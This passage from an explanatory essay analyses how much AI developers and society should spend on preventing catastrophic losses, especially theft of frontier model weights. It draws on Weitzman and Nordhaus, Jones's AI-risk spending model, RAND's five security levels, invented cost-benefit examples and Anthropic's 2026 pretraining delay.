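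Neither spending rule helps if the expected loss is infinite. Any measure that lowers the chance of every loss by the same proportion is then worth any finite price, with or without a disproportion factor of 10. The Gordon-Loeb ceiling, 37 per cent of the expected loss, would also be infinite. In practice, someone has to choose the largest loss to consider, and that may matter much more than the disproportion factor.

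William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too limited for it to apply to many real risks, and he developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires near-zero consumption to be infinitely bad. If it were, Nordhaus pointed out, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a hit. Societies do not behave like this, and he thought it more realistic to treat such disasters as extremely but not infinitely bad.

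Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of cases. The frequency of collapses fell so quickly with their size that, on his figures, people would have to be about twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumed for the theorem to hold. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", though he accepted that extreme events could matter greatly without making the expected loss infinite.

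The asteroid example is persuasive, but the historical evidence is weaker. The worst figures in the data come from Liberia, which collapsed while other countries could still trade with it and send aid. Nobody could estimate from records of past recessions and wars how likely a global catastrophe is, or how far consumption would fall in one.

Nordhaus's most useful point for spending decisions is that the theorem includes no policies. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect the budget for preventing smaller ones, however much they add to the expected loss. The marginal rule also counts only the loss that a measure removes. But this doesn't exclude the worst losses when a single measure prevents harms of every size. For example, a lock that keeps a thief away from a dangerous virus prevents both the mildest and the worst epidemics the virus could cause.

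### Spending to prevent human extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids infinite losses by valuing each life at $10 million, in line with the figures that US government agencies use for safety policy. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

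In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Jones's main case has three assumptions about that risk:

- It is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

The last two are guesses, and Jones varies them widely. When he gives no value to future generations, he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

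Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33 per cent of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages, from the March 2025 version, are too high for the assumptions behind them. Removing the whole 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12 per cent of GDP a year over ten years. Only half of the risk is removable, so society should spend at most about 6 per cent a year, yet the model's recommended figure is 15.8 per cent. The cause is apparently a mismatch of units. Spending in the model is a share of ten years' income, but the value of a life is in single years of consumption. This makes the benefit ten times too large relative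 to the cost, which unintentionally applies a disproportion factor of 10.

Without that factor, the best spending in the main case is zero. Spending an entire year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. Even the first dollar would return about 40 cents. The simulations have the same problem, with an accidental factor of between 5 and 20 depending on how many years pass before the risk arrives.

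Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still justify very large spending if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. With the units corrected and nothing else changed, the model gives spending of 15.8 per cent of GDP for a 10 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

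If the risk is only 1 per cent and half of it is removable, the 37 per cent ceiling applies, because each dollar in Jones's model removes the same proportion of the removable risk. At a disproportion factor of 1, no level of effectiveness could then justify spending more than about $18,400 per person over the decade. That is about 2.2 per cent of GDP, or roughly $600 billion a year for the United States. The sum is large because the calculation counts the life of everyone in the country. A company that counted only its own losses would have little reason to spend nearly that much. Jones describes the externalities of AI companies' decisions as "huge", and asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on to pay for safety research.

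## Theft of frontier AI model weights

To apply either rule to a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), a company needs to know who might steal the model's weights, how well each defence would stop them and how much each defence would cost. Researchers have made far more progress on the first question than on the other two.

### Five levels of security

For its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 specialists in AI, information security and national security. The report defines five security levels, each based on which attackers it would probably stop.

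| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second check, such as a code sent to a phone, when staff log in |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys that resist fake login pages |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Computers that run only approved programs |
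| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks for training and research |

Because the security levels do not include probabilities, a company that moves from SL3 to SL4 knows which attackers it can now resist better, but not how much the chance of theft has fallen. Both the Gordon-Loeb model and the ALARP test depend on that figure.

States are hard to stop partly because they can stockpile software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. RAND reports that a single flaw sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, and that Chinese law requires people who find one to tell the state before they tell the maker. Several layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two such flaws but not an attacker who has fifty.

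Leading developers have improved their security slowly. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most of them were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish considered SL5 necessary because the best-resourced states were likely to make these companies a priority. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them at roughly SL3 by the middle of 2026. Both figures are informed guesses because, as Thiergart points out in the talk *Security*, companies do not publish their level.

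Anthropic has adopted some measures that belong to SL4. Its computers run only approved programs, and its network limits how fast data can leave. RAND's SL4 calls for a hardware limit, which should be harder for an intruder to switch off. But the company has also made basic mistakes. In March 2026 it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and in April unauthorised users reached its restricted Mythos Preview model through access it had given a contractor. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but a company that makes such mistakes is probably a long way from stopping a determined intelligence agency.

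### What more security costs

RAND thought in 2024 that developers could adopt most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. The recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for disloyal staff. RAND also thought that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable states was not yet possible, and estimated that developing the necessary technology might take five years.

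Monetary estimates are much rarer. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's total budget, but warned that the figure was not well calibrated. For a company that spends $60 billion a year, this would be about $20 billion a year.

Securing model weights may burden a company most by slowing its research. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that equipment and security staff are a fairly small part of the burden. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and if teams cannot discuss their methods, fewer people notice mistakes. Brundage thinks a company could not accept a measure that halved its pace of research while its rivals were only months behind.

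How much security hampers research depends on what the company is trying to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect research methods, which exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. At the two highest security levels, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, pass government vetting and accept limits on travel. Weights sit on servers, so a company can protect them with less interference in its employees' daily work.

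### Policies without a ratio

By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that every policy except that of Naver, a South Korean company, included commitments on weight security. METR also found that the typical policy bases security on what a model can do. A model that could help novices make biological weapons, for example, needs better protection than one that could not.

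These policies set a standard for the remaining risk, not for how much a company must spend. Under its policy, Anthropic aimed to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. Neither phrase makes clear whether a company may reject a safeguard because it costs two or ten times the value of the harm it would prevent. Read strictly, the policies resemble HSE's upper limit on risk, above which risk must be reduced whatever the cost, but the companies themselves decide what is acceptable.

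The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including disloyal insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt protections to stop them. They do not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The Code also requires them to sort each major risk into measurable tiers, but it does not set a ratio of cost to benefit.

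California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security. Anthropic has asked for stricter law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company's 2026 proposal for federal legislation included security requirements for weights and would let the government block risky models.

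RAND does not supply a ratio either. It lists considerations such as how dangerous a model is and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave the cost-benefit analysis to each organisation. A developer can find detailed advice on how to stop a given attacker, but it has to decide for itself whether doing so is worth the money.

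### Whether the market will provide enough

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect weights that are expensive to train. Ladish thought these reasons might lead some companies to reach SL3 or even SL4, but not SL5. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders, which gives a company too little reason to prevent it. The company itself may not suffer much either, because, as Brundage points out, the public might never learn of the theft, and the company's reputation could then escape damage.

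*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, examines seven American schemes that get organisations to adopt security standards in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments. In each case, a government or an industry body had concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

That finding mostly reflects what the schemes' founders believed. The history of the electricity grid is stronger evidence. For years the industry relied on voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. A failure at one company could cut off its neighbours' power as well as its own, so each company's private incentive to follow the standards was too small.

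Compulsory standards can fail too. The government office that enforces the rules on health records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. The legal authority for the chemical scheme expired in 2023. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of the seven schemes produced the best security, because too little data is public.

In AI, they see the additional problem that developers are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that does not. A common standard reduces this disadvantage because rivals have to bear the cost too. Of the four approaches they compare, they expect government-enforced standards to protect best against state attackers and to burden the industry most. They recommend choosing an approach according to how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become, and put no monetary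 value on either the protection or the burden.

### A theft with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of having its most capable model's weights stolen. A theft would cost the company $50 billion, mainly because rivals would catch up. A package of security measures costing $2 billion a year would cut the chance to 8 per cent.

The package lowers the annual probability of a $50 billion loss by two percentage points, which is worth $1 billion a year, but it costs $2 billion a year. The company rejects it at a disproportion factor of 1 but accepts it at a factor of 3, which allows spending up to $3 billion for the same benefit.

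Suppose a theft would also do $500 billion of harm to outsiders, for example through cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the model. The same reduction of two percentage points is then worth $11 billion, and the package easily passes at a factor of 1. In the last row of the table, the only way to achieve that reduction costs $40 billion instead of $2 billion.

| Yearly cost | Outsiders' loss counted | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
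|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | None | $1 billion | 2.0 | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| $2 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | 1.0 | Breaks even | Buy | Buy |
| $2 billion | $500 billion | $11 billion | 0.2 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $40 billion | $500 billion | $11 billion | 3.6 | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |

The first row multiplies the company's own loss by the factor. HSE would not do this, so under its method a company that harmed nobody else could refuse the package at any factor. The other three rows give the same result under HSE's method, provided all of the outsiders' loss is harm to people, which does not include stolen money or lost business.

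If the company counts only its own loss, a factor of 10 raises the most it should pay from $1 billion to $10 billion. Also counting the $500 billion of outsiders' losses raises the $1 billion to $11 billion without any factor. Whether to count outsiders' losses could therefore matter more than whether the factor should be 3 or 10.

The size of the outsiders' loss can matter even more. At $50 billion, the $2 billion package barely breaks even. At $5 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $101 billion a year, and even the $40 billion package would pass at a factor of 1. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these figures, and the hundredfold gap between them is much wider than the range of factors that HSE suggests for risks to the public, which runs from 2 to 10.

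### What would change the estimates

A stolen model is most dangerous while nobody else can get an equally capable one. Some developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. RAND sees no point in guarding copies of a model once its weights are public. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

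Suppose the $500 billion estimate assumed that harm would build up steadily over two years. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared six months after the theft, the theft would account for only a quarter of that harm, or $125 billion. The benefit of the security package would fall from $11 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The $2 billion package would still be worth buying, but the $40 billion one would cost more than 11 times its benefit and fail the gross disproportion test even with a factor of 10.

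But harm may not build up steadily. A thief with a model that is good at finding software flaws could do most of the damage in the first few weeks, before developers fix them. An open-weight release six months later would then make little difference to the total harm. Each new frontier model also renews the lead over open-weight models, so the company always has something worth stealing.

The estimate also depends on which attackers the package stops. If states account for eight of the ten percentage points, a package that stops every criminal but no state would achieve the reduction in the example. Its value would depend on what criminals would do with the weights. They might cause less harm than a state with military ambitions, but they might cause more if they published the weights.

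A state that fails to steal a model may build its own. The main fear in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) is that authoritarian governments will develop models more powerful than American ones. Better protection of American weights could slow a government down but would not prevent this. If the state would have had an equally capable model a year later anyway, a company should count only the harm that the state could do by having one a year earlier.

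A company's shareholders can lose no more than its market value, however much harm a theft does. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026. Suppose a developer of that value were liable for all the harm from a $5 trillion catastrophe. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points would be worth about $101 billion to society but only $17 billion to the shareholders. They would refuse the $40 billion package, although it costs less than half its value to society.

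This is the problem of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes, and here the harm may be too large for even one of the world's most valuable companies to pay for. In practice, the shareholders' loss would usually be well below the limit, because a victim would have to trace the attack to the stolen model and show that the developer had been careless. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for such carelessness but does not think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him and supports him on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

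### Whether to defend against states

Brundage takes seriously the argument that keeping states out is hopeless or too costly, though he jokingly calls the people who make it "security doomers". Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged a uranium plant that Iran had worked hard to protect. A frontier developer has to defend a complicated system that changes constantly, and many of its most important researchers are foreigners who could not easily get security clearance. If extreme measures drove them away, the company would lose the lead it was trying to protect.

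The Gordon-Loeb model partly supports this view, because it recommends no new spending on class II information above a certain vulnerability. But that result depends on the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a state attacks, the existing barrier stops only 5 per cent of attacks, and $1 billion buys a second barrier that is just as good. The class II formula then recommends no new spending unless a successful theft would cause a loss of more than about $205 billion.

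With the invented losses used earlier, the company's own potential loss is 10 per cent of $50 billion, or $5 billion, so it should spend nothing. If it also counts outsiders' losses, the potential loss is $55 billion, and even protection that gives an attack a 95 per cent chance of success is worth improving. The best spending is then about $19 billion, which would cut that chance to 35 per cent and reduce the expected loss by almost $33 billion.

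The calculation assumes that more spending can keep adding independent barriers. One objection is that a state that gets past the first barrier has probably found a way past the others too, for example by bribing an administrator. In that case, the $19 billion would achieve much less.

Brundage proposes concentrating on the weights, which he thinks companies can protect even if they cannot protect all their research secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to copy them, because staff and customers can use the model without direct access to them. A company can therefore keep the weights inside a data centre and restrict the traffic that leaves it.

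For example, a model with a trillion parameters might take up two terabytes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte of unchecked data per second, a thief would need about 23 days to send the whole file, or over seven months at a tenth of that speed. The guards would have that long to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so Brundage would combine it with physical guards and require several people to approve any transfer.

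He compares weights with nuclear weapons and with the secret keys that secure internet traffic, both of which their owners have mostly kept safe. The comparison with keys is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is small enough to stay inside one sealed device, whereas a popular model has to run on many chips at once, often in several data centres.

Protecting the weights also does not stop every form of copying. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called *distillation*, or learn the developer's training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brundage replies that distilled models have so far been worse than the originals, and that secret methods have limited use without the computing power to apply them.

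Imperfect security can also deter an attacker. In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker gives up when the chance of success is too low to justify the cost of an attempt. Brundage cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on the Iranian plant. If stealing the weights cost that much and success saved the thief $5 billion in training costs, then by Ebel and Mitra's formula the company could deter the theft by reducing the chance of success to about 18 per cent. If an attempt cost $10 million, the chance would have to fall to 0.2 per cent. Making attacks more expensive can therefore be as useful as making them less likely to succeed. But a state that valued the model at $100 billion for military reasons would not be deterred from a $1 billion attempt until the chance of success fell to about 1 per cent.

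Brundage also thinks developers and governments can share the cost of new defences, such as chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs. If four developers split the $40 billion package in the example, each would pay $10 billion for a benefit of $11 billion, so the package would pass at a factor of 1. This assumes that the benefit of protecting one company doesn't depend on whether the others are protected. But a thief who fails at one company might succeed at another, in which case protecting only three of the four would achieve much less.

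Others would set a minimum level of security without waiting for such estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues, on precautionary grounds, that companies should protect their riskiest internal models, including those that researchers run without the usual safeguards, well enough to stop the attackers associated with SL4. The argument is strongest if nobody can estimate the chance of theft, because a company can then justify almost any level of security by choosing a convenient figure. The company also could not recall stolen weights if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

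A minimum that ignored cost entirely could still be very wasteful. If outsiders stood to lose only $50 billion, the $40 billion package would cost 20 times its benefit. The article does not propose ignoring cost entirely, and warns that proposals that ignore implementation costs will lead to "further inertia". If the technology for SL5 does not exist, a company could comply with an SL5 requirement only by keeping the model off the internet or delaying its training.

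*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed a version of this requirement, in which the government would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in security. Auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well a company protects its weights. Repeating these tests after each security improvement could also supply some of the evidence that the economic rule lacks, by showing how much harder the weights had become to steal. The tests would not show how often real attackers were likely to try.

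### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects and that its existing models would remain available. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal.

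The announcement cited a "higher standard of safety" to justify the delay and did not compare its cost with its benefit. For a rough comparison, again with invented numbers, suppose the delay costs the company $5 billion and improves security for a year. If the company counts only its own $50 billion loss from a theft, the delay has to cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points to break even, which would mean eliminating the risk. If it also counts the $500 billion loss to outsiders, a cut of about 0.9 percentage points is enough.

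The cost is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on whether the delay loses revenue or only postpones it. HSE does not let a company count postponed production as a cost, but delaying an AI model may lose revenue permanently. Customers may go to a rival, and a newer model will probably replace the delayed one on much the same date as before, so the company would lose six weeks of sales.

Society may lose much less than the company does. If a customer buys a similar service from a rival, the rival gains most of what Anthropic loses. The loss to society is what the better model would have achieved in those six weeks, for example in medical research. Fingleton's proposed reform of ALARP would count that loss explicitly.

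Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

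The two views are compatible, because a company could lose six weeks of sales while its research fell only a few days behind. Lifland's estimate suggests that a pause in pretraining delays progress far less than a security measure that permanently slows all research. A measure that made research 10 per cent slower would delay progress by more than five weeks every year.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), rising about 8 per cent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced it alongside several other measures and proposals, and the shares had been volatile since the company's recent stock market listing. Some readers also wondered whether the delay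 would have happened anyway, as a normal gap between models.

A company also loses less by delaying if its rivals delay too. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. Neither company can count on the other to do so again, and a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to start training before its security is ready.
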